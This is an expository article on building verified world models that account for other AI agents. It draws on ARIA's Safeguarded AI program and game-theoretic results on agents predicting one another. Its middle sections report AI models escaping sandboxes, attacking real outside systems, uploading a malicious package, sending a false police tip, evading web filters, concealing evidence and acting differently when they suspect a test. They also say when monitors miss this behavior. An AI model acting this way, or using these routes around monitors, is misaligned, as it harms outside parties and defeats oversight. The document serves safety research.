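# Modeling other AI systems as agents inside a verified world model

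## What a safety guarantee assumes about other AI systems

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches in which developers equip a system with a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a proof that it meets a formal requirement. The proof concerns a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, which increasingly include other AI systems that trade on the same markets and draw power from the same grids. Some may pursue goals their makers never intended. Others may be copies of the system being verified, or may work for an adversary. The strength of the guarantee can depend more on how the description treats these other systems than on what the developers prove about their own system.

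*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the approach and defined it by three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often an upper bound on the probability of failure. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model and issues a certificate, a proof or other evidence that outsiders can check.

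An appendix to the paper puts this in symbols. A policy $\pi$ takes the history of observations and actions and returns probabilities for the system's next action. A world model $m$ takes the current state of the world and the system's action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair $(\pi, m)$, the verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permissible range. The result therefore depends on $m$ as well as $\pi$, but $m$ takes only one action as input, that of the system being verified. The set that $m$ returns must already account for whatever other agents do.

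A developer can prove some properties of an AI system from its inputs and outputs alone, without a world model. One example is that small changes to an image never alter a classifier's answer. Dalrymple (2024) points out in *Safeguarded AI* that no kind of physical safety can be proved this way. For example, showing that a controller will not black out a city requires a model of the grid. The resulting proof puts an upper limit on the probability of a blackout, provided that the grid behaves in one of the ways the model allows. If the modeler left out a cause of blackouts, the city is still exposed to it even though the proof is correct.

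Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the risk of model error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is about 0.37 for an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps. This correction is sensible for sensors and turbines, but it is circular for other AI systems, because estimating the chance $\varepsilon$ that they depart from the model already requires a forecast of their behavior.

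### ARIA's program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that pays for high-risk research, funds the approach through a £59 million program, according to the program page, *Safeguarded AI*. The idea is older than the program. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, by Kolly and Segerie, describes a scheme by David "davidad" Dalrymple in which advanced AI systems help people write a very large formal world model, and developers then train and verify a policy inside it. As ARIA's program director, Dalrymple narrowed this to a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI agent act only within guardrails backed by checkable certificates. The narrower plan included a demonstration in at least one practical domain, with balancing an electricity grid among the candidates. Other AI systems were part of the motivation from the start, because the long-term purpose included defending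 humanity against "rogue AIs".

The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected for a year. Dalrymple expected many of the machine-learning capabilities the program needed to arrive soon anyway, so a dedicated team to develop them looked much less valuable. In the program's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the current director, Ammann, confirms that the £18 million meant for that work went to tooling for mathematical modeling and proof. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The program's first applications are now in cybersecurity, and it ends at the end of 2027.

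ARIA dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical equipment. The first-phase projects will still run to completion, and Ammann still lists energy dispatch among possible later uses. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their targets include containing AI agents. The open call on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do, so it is a description of another agent. Security engineers are used to writing one down before they prove anything, which modelers of power grids have had less reason to do.

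### The quantifier over other agents

In an example with invented numbers, a verified controller holds 100 MW of reserve power that it can release at once. Other companies' AI systems run ten batteries on the same grid. In any one period, each battery may swing 20 MW against the grid, for instance by charging when power is short. The reserve covers five such swings, but if six happen in the same period, they add up to 120 MW and the grid fails.

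Suppose the verifier proves that the controller always releases its reserve correctly. Then the grid fails exactly when six or more batteries swing in the same period. We can't work out how likely that is by studying the controller further, so the world model has to include an account of how the batteries behave.

One account is that each battery swings with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. The probability of failure in a period is then

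$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{10-k}\approx 0.00015,$$

or about one period in 6,800. Another account leaves each battery free to do as it likes. All ten may then swing together, and the lowest upper bound that anyone can prove is 1. The controller is the same in both calculations, and so is the proof about it.

The general form is easy to write down. Let $\sigma$ stand for the policies of all the other agents taken together, and $F(\pi,\sigma)$ for the probability of failure when the verified system follows $\pi$ and the others follow $\sigma$. A claim that failure has probability at most $\delta$ has no definite meaning until someone settles which $\sigma$ it refers to. The modeler can fix one, and prove $F(\pi,\sigma_0)\le\delta$. The modeler can name a set $\Sigma$ and prove

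$$F(\pi,\sigma)\le\delta\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\Sigma,$$

or can let $\Sigma$ contain every policy there is. Leaving the other agents out of the model does not avoid the choice, because it fixes $\sigma_0$ at "they do nothing" or at whatever average conduct the historical data happened to record. Nor does a probability distribution over several candidate policies, which averages out to a single distribution over behavior. Every guarantee about a shared environment therefore contains a quantifier over the other agents, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

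Between these extremes, the bound changes quickly with the assumed swing probability. Suppose the modeler assumes only that the batteries swing independently and with the same probability, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2. The proof then has to hold at 0.2, and the bound rises to about 0.0064, more than forty times the first figure. Independence is itself a strong assumption, and a doubtful one if several batteries run copies of one model. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that an AI agent breaks a security rule. They write that one cannot easily assume independence in many such applications, and their method gives rigorous bounds without it.

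Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank safety guarantees by the scenarios they cover. Empirical guarantees cover tested inputs, distributional guarantees cover inputs from a stated distribution, and universal guarantees cover every action the AI could emit. They prove a universal guarantee, in which the verifier treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action of a permitted type. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis also calls for a guarantee that "universally quantifies", but over an infinite family of plausible initial conditions, so someone has to decide which conditions are plausible. That guarantee does not cover the policies of other agents unless the initial conditions include them.

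### Nondeterminism, and what the framework prescribes

Computer scientists call a model nondeterministic when it lists possible behaviors without assigning them probabilities. Many newcomers confuse this with randomness. A battery that swings on the toss of a fair coin is random, and ten such batteries bring down the example grid with probability 0.38. A nondeterministic battery may or may not swing, with no probability given for either, so the proof must hold in both cases. With ten of these, the upper bound on the probability of bringing down the grid is 1. A model can also combine the two by leaving open which of several random policies an agent follows.

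The two devices reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty comes with probabilities, while Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, covers cases where nobody can responsibly assign them. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to handle both, so $m$ returns a *set* of distributions rather than a single one. For this, the earlier plan that Kolly and Segerie describe relied on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision under uncertainty that computes expected values under the least favorable member of a set of world models.

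Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behavior that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, and they observe that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose a nondeterministic world model instead, which specifies a class of possible behaviors for each human. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every combination of these behaviors. They then add a single sentence: "The same applies to other highly complex systems."

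An advanced AI system is surely a highly complex system, so the sentence implicitly covers it. Elsewhere the paper mentions that deployed systems will meet adversaries, "human actors (or other AIs)", who try to break their safety measures and may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. In its worked example of a self-driving car, the world model includes behavior models for the other agents in the scene, which are expected to be stochastic and partly learned from data. In the two-player game it discusses, the second player is a human who shares the AI system's reward. Neither the main text nor the appendices treat AI agents separately.

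The advice for modeling humans leaves a gap when applied to AI systems, because it relies on known limits to behavior. A modeler can allow for a wide range of pedestrian behaviors and still have a small class, since nobody runs at 60 km/h and a crowd does not double overnight. For software, there is no obvious place to set the limits. The software may act faster than the controller, run in thousands of instances, or become more capable after the verifier has issued the certificate.

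### Soundness and vacuity

A guarantee can go wrong in two opposite ways, the first of which is to be false. A bound is *sound* if the true probability of failure is no higher than the stated one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on an eleven-step scale, and soundness is level 9, the second highest. Even at that level, the bound is sound only relative to the world model. For it to hold for the real grid, the model must be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Under the definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the model should meet this condition wherever feasible, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the ability to "soundly over approximate" a wide range of application domains as a goal of the program's theory work. People disagree about whether overapproximation is a sensible demand when the system being modeled is another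 AI.

A guarantee can also be *vacuous*, meaning that its bound is true but too weak to inform any decision. The extreme case is "the failure probability is at most 1", which holds for every controller, including a broken one.

Avoiding one of these failures makes the other more likely. If $\Sigma$ is contained in a larger set $\Sigma'$, the worst case over $\Sigma'$ is at least as bad as the worst case over $\Sigma$. Each behavior the modeler adds for soundness can therefore raise the bound or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. For the plan they describe, Kolly and Segerie ask for a set of world models large enough that reality is not too distant from it. In the battery example, the bound of 0.00015 is sound only if the batteries are independent and swing no more than a tenth of the time. A bound of 1 is sound however the batteries behave, but it is useless to a grid operator.

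Whether a bound is vacuous depends on the decision it informs, so there is no fixed threshold. A bound of 0.0064 per period is enough for an operator who can tolerate 0.01, but not for one whose limit is 0.001. An unrestricted quantifier can still produce a non-vacuous result. A controller with 200 MW of reserve could absorb all ten swings, and its failure probability would be 0 for every behavior in the model. This requires twice the reserve, and the proof still assumes that there are ten batteries and that none can swing more than 20 MW.

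### Copies, opponents and misaligned systems

How large the set must be depends on what the modeler knows about the agents in it, which varies greatly between kinds of AI system.

The modeler knows nearly everything about a copy of the verified system, because the copy has the same policy $\pi$ and the same certificate. The modeler doesn't know what each copy will observe, or whether many copies will take the same action at the same time. The certificate also shows only that the system met one specification in one world model, which may have contained no copies.

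An opponent's system has a clear purpose, since its owner wants the verified system to fail or lose, but the owner has every reason to keep its policy, hardware and the extent of its abilities secret. It can also adapt. An opponent who learns that the controller holds 100 MW knows that it needs six batteries, not five, to cause a failure. The worst case fairly describes what such an agent is trying to bring about, so a probability of 0.1 estimated from quieter times is of little use in predicting its behavior.

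A misaligned system pursues goals other than those its developers intended. It need not be hostile to the grid. It might swing its battery to earn money under a badly written reward and cause the blackout as a side effect. The categories can overlap, as when an opponent steals a copy or the verified system turns out to be misaligned in a way the specification missed. Usually, though, the misaligned system belongs to a cooperative company, which can hand over the logs and perhaps the model's weights. The modeler then has plenty of data on what the system did but no reliable knowledge of its goals. The data may also be misleading. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could recognize features peculiar to a test environment and use them to subvert the evaluation.

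## Why models fitted to observed behavior are hard to trust for AI systems

When an agent's goals are unclear, the obvious way to describe it is with a fitted model, which is a probability distribution over its actions estimated from its past behavior. In the battery example, an engineer would divide the number of periods in which a battery swung against the grid by the number of periods on record, and enter the result, say 0.1, in the world model. The proof then covers only this policy, $\sigma_0$.

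The bound applies to the real grid only if the record is long enough to include rare actions, the policy stays the same, and the conditions of use resemble those in the data. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without help from its test driver. Its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only under the same operating conditions. The inference might no longer hold if human drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them. For powerful AI systems, they advise assuming that conditions will shift, because the systems are likely to create new situations.

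### How much data is enough

If an agent has never taken some action in $N$ independent observations, we can say with 95% confidence that it takes that action at a rate below about $3/N$. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 observations, all of the same policy.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI systems, reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the review found three incidents in which Claude had gained access to the systems of real outside organizations. A fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September shows that the three incidents comprised six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 1,000 runs would have missed all six with probability 0.96.

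The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, saw a far higher rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of the institute's 43 runs, about one in five. The institute tested one system with internet access deliberately switched on, while the larger count pools several systems and covers only break-ins, so neither figure is a general rate for Claude. A world model needs the rate for the exact system and conditions it describes, and usually nobody has measured that.

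### New versions, prompts and tools

A battery's owner can replace its control software overnight. To see how much such a change matters, Anthropic put eight Claude systems through simulated versions of the incidents. In one, a capture-the-flag exercise, the system had to break into a target and retrieve hidden data, but the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. The researchers counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious software package. In another scenario, the systems could not complete their tasks without probing or breaking out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment.

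| Claude system | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates show how much a bound could change when the AI system changes, although they were not measured on batteries. Ten independent batteries that each swing with probability 0.22, the rate for Opus 4.7, bring down the example grid with probability 0.01. With Mythos 5's rate of 0.82, that probability is 0.98, and with its successor's rate of 0.33, it is 0.07. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke misbehavior.

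The same assessment gives little reason to expect a system's conduct in one situation to predict its conduct in another. The researchers took transcripts of three real incidents, cut each off just before a harmful step, and let nine systems choose the next action. Opus 5 avoided the harmful step every time in the first transcript, almost never in the second, and about half the time in the third. Sonnet 5 also avoided it every time in the first, but only about a quarter of the time in the second.

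Small changes in training can matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a system for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic released that version because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now thinks dropping the exercises was a mistake that probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned.

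Even with fixed weights, an AI system may receive a prompt that isn't in the record of its behavior. When researchers replayed moments from the Mythos 5 incident and added a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. It stopped in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier, and never stopped without a reminder. A fitted model that averages over prompts would be wrong in all of these cases. Tools also matter. All four incidents in the assessment began with a configuration error that gave Claude internet access, although according to its prompt it had none.

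### Behavior under test

Much of what anyone knows about an AI system comes from tests, and many systems can detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025 and quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, describes a test suite with three core scenarios, including an attempted murder and the framing of someone for financial crimes. The system often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent behavior in real situations of that kind.

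The same system later behaved quite differently. During an evaluation in July 2026, it used a real website to send a police department a false tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

Suspecting a test can make a system behave better or worse, so a modeler cannot correct for the effect by simply adding a safety margin. Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected a test, according to the financial news site Upstox. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it hid important problems. In the capture-the-flag scenario, by contrast, systems took severely harmful actions only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful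 runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

That conclusion was correct in the simulation but false in the original incident, where Mythos 5 acted on it for hours against real systems. When other instances of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. A modeler would therefore have to predict what the agent will believe about its surroundings, as well as how it will act on each belief. Anthropic concedes that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

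Safer testing may widen the gap between test records and real use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders but makes the test record less like use on the open web. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case in which someone has planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. Ordinary testing would be very unlikely to reveal it.

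### Agents that can read the world model

Certificates exist so that outsiders can check them, so other agents may be able to read the world model too. This makes the model's average accuracy on past data a less reliable guide to its future accuracy. Suppose a fitted model mispredicts an agent's next action with probability 0.001, averaged over the recorded situations. Of 1,000 equally common situations, it might always be right in 999 and always wrong in one. The error rate stays at 0.001 as long as situations occur at their recorded frequencies. But an agent that knows which situation the model gets wrong, and can bring it about at will, can raise the error rate to 1.

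Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a warehouse robot whose search for reward leads it, without any hostile intent, to a place where its world model is wrong. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a rarely visited shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the data contains no forklifts there. Delgrange adds that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed distribution of data, which no longer holds once policies change.

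This is a thought experiment, but something close to it happened in part of the Mythos 5 incident, when Mythos 5 used an accurate description of routine behavior to plan an attack. It read in a document that a user of the target system regularly installed a certain Python package, which nobody had yet registered on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. It decided to register the name, upload malicious code and wait for the next installation. The code reached 15 outside machines, probably all scanners run by security companies. The document was part of the exercise, and the plan may even have been the exercise's intended solution.

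### Actions absent from the record

A fitted model gives probabilities to actions that someone has seen. Statisticians can also estimate the probability that the next action will be new. The Good–Turing estimate, for instance, divides the number of actions seen exactly once by the total number of observations. However, this assumes that the policy stays the same, and it doesn't predict what the new action will be or how much damage it will do.

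Models fitted to observed behavior are even harder to trust when the agents are more capable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape an isolated test environment, and had then breached the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune reported. Earlier logs are of little use for predicting an attack through a flaw that nobody had found. Anthropic could build a simplified simulation of the attack only after it became public. None of Anthropic's eight production systems carried out the attack in the simulation, but a variant of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the simulation measures willingness rather than skill.

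New actions can be simple. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups milder cases into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. The use of link shorteners may be the hardest case for a modeler, because a list of ways around a web filter could easily omit such ordinary services.

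Even a detailed record of past misconduct can omit an important kind of behavior. Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the four incidents of the September assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that, in the UK institute's tests, agents running on a Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. A model fitted only to the four incidents would have had no example of concealment.

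### Predicting the result but not the moves

Some things about a more capable agent are easier to predict. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) use the example of a chess program that plays far better than its human opponent. The human can predict with great confidence that the program will win, but can't predict its next move, since anyone who could would play as well as the program does.

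This prediction relies on knowing that the program is trying to win, that it is much stronger than the other player, and that the rules will not change during the game. Under similar conditions, a world model can predict that an opponent's system will bring $F(\pi,\sigma)$ close to the highest value that any policy available to the opponent could reach, though it cannot supply the policy $\sigma$ itself. For the controller with 100 MW of reserve and an opponent who commands all ten batteries, that means a blackout. The forecast is informative, but it matches the worst case, so it gives no reason to lower the bound.

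A misaligned system's goal may be unknown, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask what can be predicted across many goals. They model an agent that always takes the best feasible strategy for its utility function, in a world divided into regions. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility. Suppose it can gather resources in such a region without permanently losing any, using only resources it does not need elsewhere. They prove that a strategy that does so is feasible and scores at least as well as one that gathers nothing there. An agent's indifference to a region therefore does not guarantee that the agent will leave it alone. For example, a battery system whose utility does not depend on the grid may still act against it if doing so earns money that the system can use elsewhere.

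The theorem depends on the assumption that the agent always finds and takes the best strategy, and current systems often don't. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it. It went on to attack outside systems, but it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan whenever an edited transcript stated unambiguously that its target was on the real internet. Modeling either system as a relentless maximizer would have led to wrong predictions.

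Under the rules of chess, no player, however strong, can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop. This holds for every sequence of moves, so someone building a world model can rely on it without predicting the player's moves. The grid with 200 MW of reserve was safe for the same reason.

### Where fitting works

Fitted models remain useful in some settings, such as large populations of agents that act almost independently. If 100 small batteries of 2 MW each replaced the ten large ones, the grid would fail if more than 50 swung together. If each swings independently with probability 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, puts the probability of failure below $e^{-32}$, or about $10^{-14}$. If the engineer has badly misjudged the rate and it is really 0.3, the bound rises to $e^{-8}$, about 0.0003, whereas the ten large batteries would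 fail with probability 0.05.

So the aggregate is robust to large errors in the fitted rate, but not to a common cause of failure. If a faulty update makes every battery swing at once with probability 0.01, the probability of failure is at least 0.01 however many batteries there are. Copies of one system are especially exposed to such shared errors.

Fitting also works better when the modeler has the weights of a system that nobody will change, because the modeler can then run it as many times as needed in the situations that matter, without waiting for them to occur. For example, an internal research model at Anthropic attacked an outside organization, realized that the target was real, and stopped. Judging from that record alone, the model seems to stop when it learns that its target is real. When Anthropic researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

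If 3,000 independent reruns produce no failures, the $3/N$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.001 on the failure rate for that system in that situation. The owner has to keep the system unchanged or refit the model after every update. The simulated situation also has to be convincing, and Anthropic cautions that its edited transcripts and simulated responses may have led to unrepresentative behavior.

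Fitting is also easier to justify over short horizons. A fitted model with an error rate of one in a thousand per step has a 99% chance of staying correct for ten steps. A controller could rely on it for a few minutes at a time and switch to a cautious mode if the other agents departed from its predictions. Delgrange proposes a version of this in which the system keeps estimating the world model's error as new data arrives and uses the estimate to limit how far ahead it plans. The proposal is a research agenda and has no experiments so far.

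A scheme like this depends on monitors that detect departures. Anthropic replayed three of its incidents through several monitors. The monitors it had recently built to block sandbox escapes reliably caught the behavior. A more general classifier, which checks each action before it runs, would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident but only 7% of the internal research model's. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the system's reasoning but only about 1% when it could, because it also treated the claim that everything was simulated as true.

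Monitors also have to catch wrong forecasts quickly. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip on July 18, and Anthropic found it in its own logs on September 28. That 72-day delay would be too long for a controller that relies on a forecast for minutes at a time.

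## Whether an agent can predict others as capable as itself

Longer records and full access to an agent's weights would fix many of the faults of fitted models. But even perfect information would not remove the difficulty that arises when the other agent is predicting too. Game theorists illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each turn a coin to heads or tails simultaneously. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ.

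A version of this game can arise on the grid. Suppose the controller can use its reserve to protect either the northern or the southern half, an opponent's system can overload either half, and the controller wins if it protects the half under attack. Suppose also that both are deterministic programs, and that each computes the other's choice exactly and picks the best reply. If the opponent attacks the north, the controller predicts this and protects the north. But the opponent predicts that too, and attacks the south instead. For any pair of choices, one side has a reason to switch, so the two programs can't both predict correctly and both pick the best reply.

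In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out that unlimited computing power doesn't help two programs predict each other, even if each has the other's source code. If each tries to predict by running the other, it simulates a program that is simulating it, and neither ever finishes. They quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who concluded that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly only if it isn't also playing the game. A machine can still predict weaker ones. For example, a machine with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops, can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict another machine with a halting oracle.

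The usual solution is to let the players randomize. If each side picks north or south with probability 1/2, neither gains by changing its policy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Each side can then predict the other's probabilities, though not which direction the other will pick, and a world model needs only the probabilities. But the definition of an equilibrium doesn't specify how either agent would come to know them.

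### The grain of truth problem

Agents might learn one another's policies. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who repeatedly play the same game and know their own payoffs but not one another's policies. Each player starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the policies the others might follow. The players update their priors by Bayes' rule as they watch the game, and always play a best response to their current beliefs. If each prior contains a *grain of truth*, their forecasts become accurate in the long run and play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer use this term to mean that the prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the policies the others actually follow.

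The condition is hard to meet. Let $\Sigma$ be the class of policies that the players consider possible. A player with beliefs over $\Sigma$ plays a best response to those beliefs, and the others are guaranteed to learn to predict it only if that best response is also in $\Sigma$. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class $\Sigma$ that contains best responses to beliefs over $\Sigma$.

*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a simple example in which two players are wrong about each other. Each is certain that the other chooses between two actions by tossing a coin of unknown bias in every period, and considers every bias possible. After almost any history, one action looks better than the other, so the best response is to play it for certain rather than toss a coin. Each player therefore behaves in a way the other has ruled out, as if each had assumed the other was less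 capable.

Some small classes of policies contain a best response to any beliefs over their own members. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The policies in this class cooperate until a set date, or until the other player defects, and defect forever after. Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, removes the property. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it is learning about.

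*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing best response doesn't repair the class. Once agent 2's beliefs cover agent 1's policy, agent 2's best response may change to one that agent 1 hasn't considered. Adding that response may change agent 1's best response again, and so on.

A modeler also cannot simply include every possible policy. For any forecasting rule, *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) constructs an opponent that plays Left whenever the rule gives Left a probability of at most 1/2, and plays Right otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least 1/2 in every period.

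### Two impossibility theorems

Nachbar then proved that the trouble affects nearly every class of policies a modeler would naturally write down. The theorem covers two players who repeat a game forever, see all past actions and discount future payoffs. In this setting, no beliefs can satisfy three conditions together. Learnability requires each player's forecasts to become accurate whenever both players use policies in the class. Consistency requires the class to contain a best response, or something arbitrarily close to one, for each player. Diversity rules out classes tailored to the answer. It requires, roughly, that the class contain trivial variants of each of its policies that swap one action for another, and that it contain, for each randomizing policy, a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the original plays with appreciable probability.

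The theorem holds in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, however patient the players are. In other games where no action is at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does, it holds if the players are impatient enough.

The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an evil twin. For any deterministic policy the controller could use in the north–south game, the evil twin is an opponent's policy that always attacks the unguarded half. If the controller could learn to predict the twin, it would see that it would lose every round and that tossing a coin would do better. So the policy can't be a best response to any beliefs that would let the controller learn to predict its twin. But diversity means the class contains the twin, and learnability means the controller must be able to learn to predict it. Therefore, no deterministic policy in the class is a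 best response. Randomizing doesn't help, because a player who randomizes optimally must be indifferent between the actions in the mix. The deterministic counterpart would then be optimal too, which the argument has ruled out.

This matters for world models because limits on complexity produce diverse classes. Nachbar's examples are the policies that remember only the last $k$ periods, those that finite automata can carry out, and those that Turing machines can carry out. If a modeler assumes that the other agent runs some program of a given kind, and ensures that every such program is learnable, the chosen class leaves out the best responses. The theorem also covers nearly best responses, so approximate optimization does not avoid the problem. In the published version, Nachbar (2005) loosely describes the result as neither player anticipating any of the opponent's best responses.

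Norman (2022) argues that learnability is too strong a requirement, because players need only be able to learn optimal play, not every policy in the class. The paper shows that this weaker condition is consistent in many of the games Nachbar covers, including coordination games. This is encouraging for agents with compatible interests, such as two battery operators who both lose money in a blackout, but less useful for an agent facing an opponent.

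*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that perfectly rational players can fail to learn to predict each other, whatever their beliefs or learning rules. Two players play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses every action with positive probability, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, a small random amount is added to each payoff and then stays fixed. The players know the distribution of these amounts but see only their own payoffs. They may be patient or impatient, and they learn only from observed actions. If the random amounts are small enough, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near an equilibrium.

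The reason is easiest to see with players who care only about the next round. For both to predict well, at least one has to randomize, and a rational player randomizes only when two actions are exactly equal in value. Suppose that, after ten rounds, B's learning rule predicts that A will play heads with probability 0.127. Then B randomizes only if

$$0.127\,a+0.873\,b=0.127\,c+0.873\,d,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are B's payoffs from heads, and $c$ and $d$ are B's payoffs from tails. Ten rounds have only finitely many possible histories, so the rule can produce only finitely many forecasts at that point. Payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution satisfy one of these equations with probability zero. The proof for players who look ahead is considerably harder, but it reaches the same conclusion.

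Foster and Young say a player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, so occasional mistakes don't count as failure. They state in their published abstract that the forecasts are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. An outside observer may still see regular behavior. If each player in matching pennies always replies to the frequencies of the other's past moves, those frequencies converge to the equilibrium, although neither player is predicting the other's next move.

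The assumptions fit an opponent's system fairly well, since a modeler rarely knows its exact payoffs and often sees only its actions. The weakest assumption is perfect rationality, because the argument doesn't apply to an agent that chooses randomly between two actions of nearly equal value. Real systems are surely closer to that than to exact optimizers.

### Reflective oracles

For more than two decades after Kalai and Lehrer's paper, the only known classes with a grain of truth were small. The reflective oracle later made a large one possible. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Fallenstein and colleagues invented it so that an agent could treat other agents as an ordinary part of its environment.

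A question consists of a program $M$, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability $p$. It asks whether $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must obey two rules:

$$\Pr(M=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the oracle answers 1},\qquad \Pr(M=1)<p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{the oracle answers 0}.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose between them at random.

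This freedom at the threshold removes the contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gives the same answer, whether 0 or 1, that answer is wrong. If the oracle instead answers 1 with probability $q$, the program returns 1 with probability $1-q$. With $q=1/2$, this probability is exactly 1/2, so either answer is allowed. No other value of $q$ works. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle gives consistent answers to all such questions at once.

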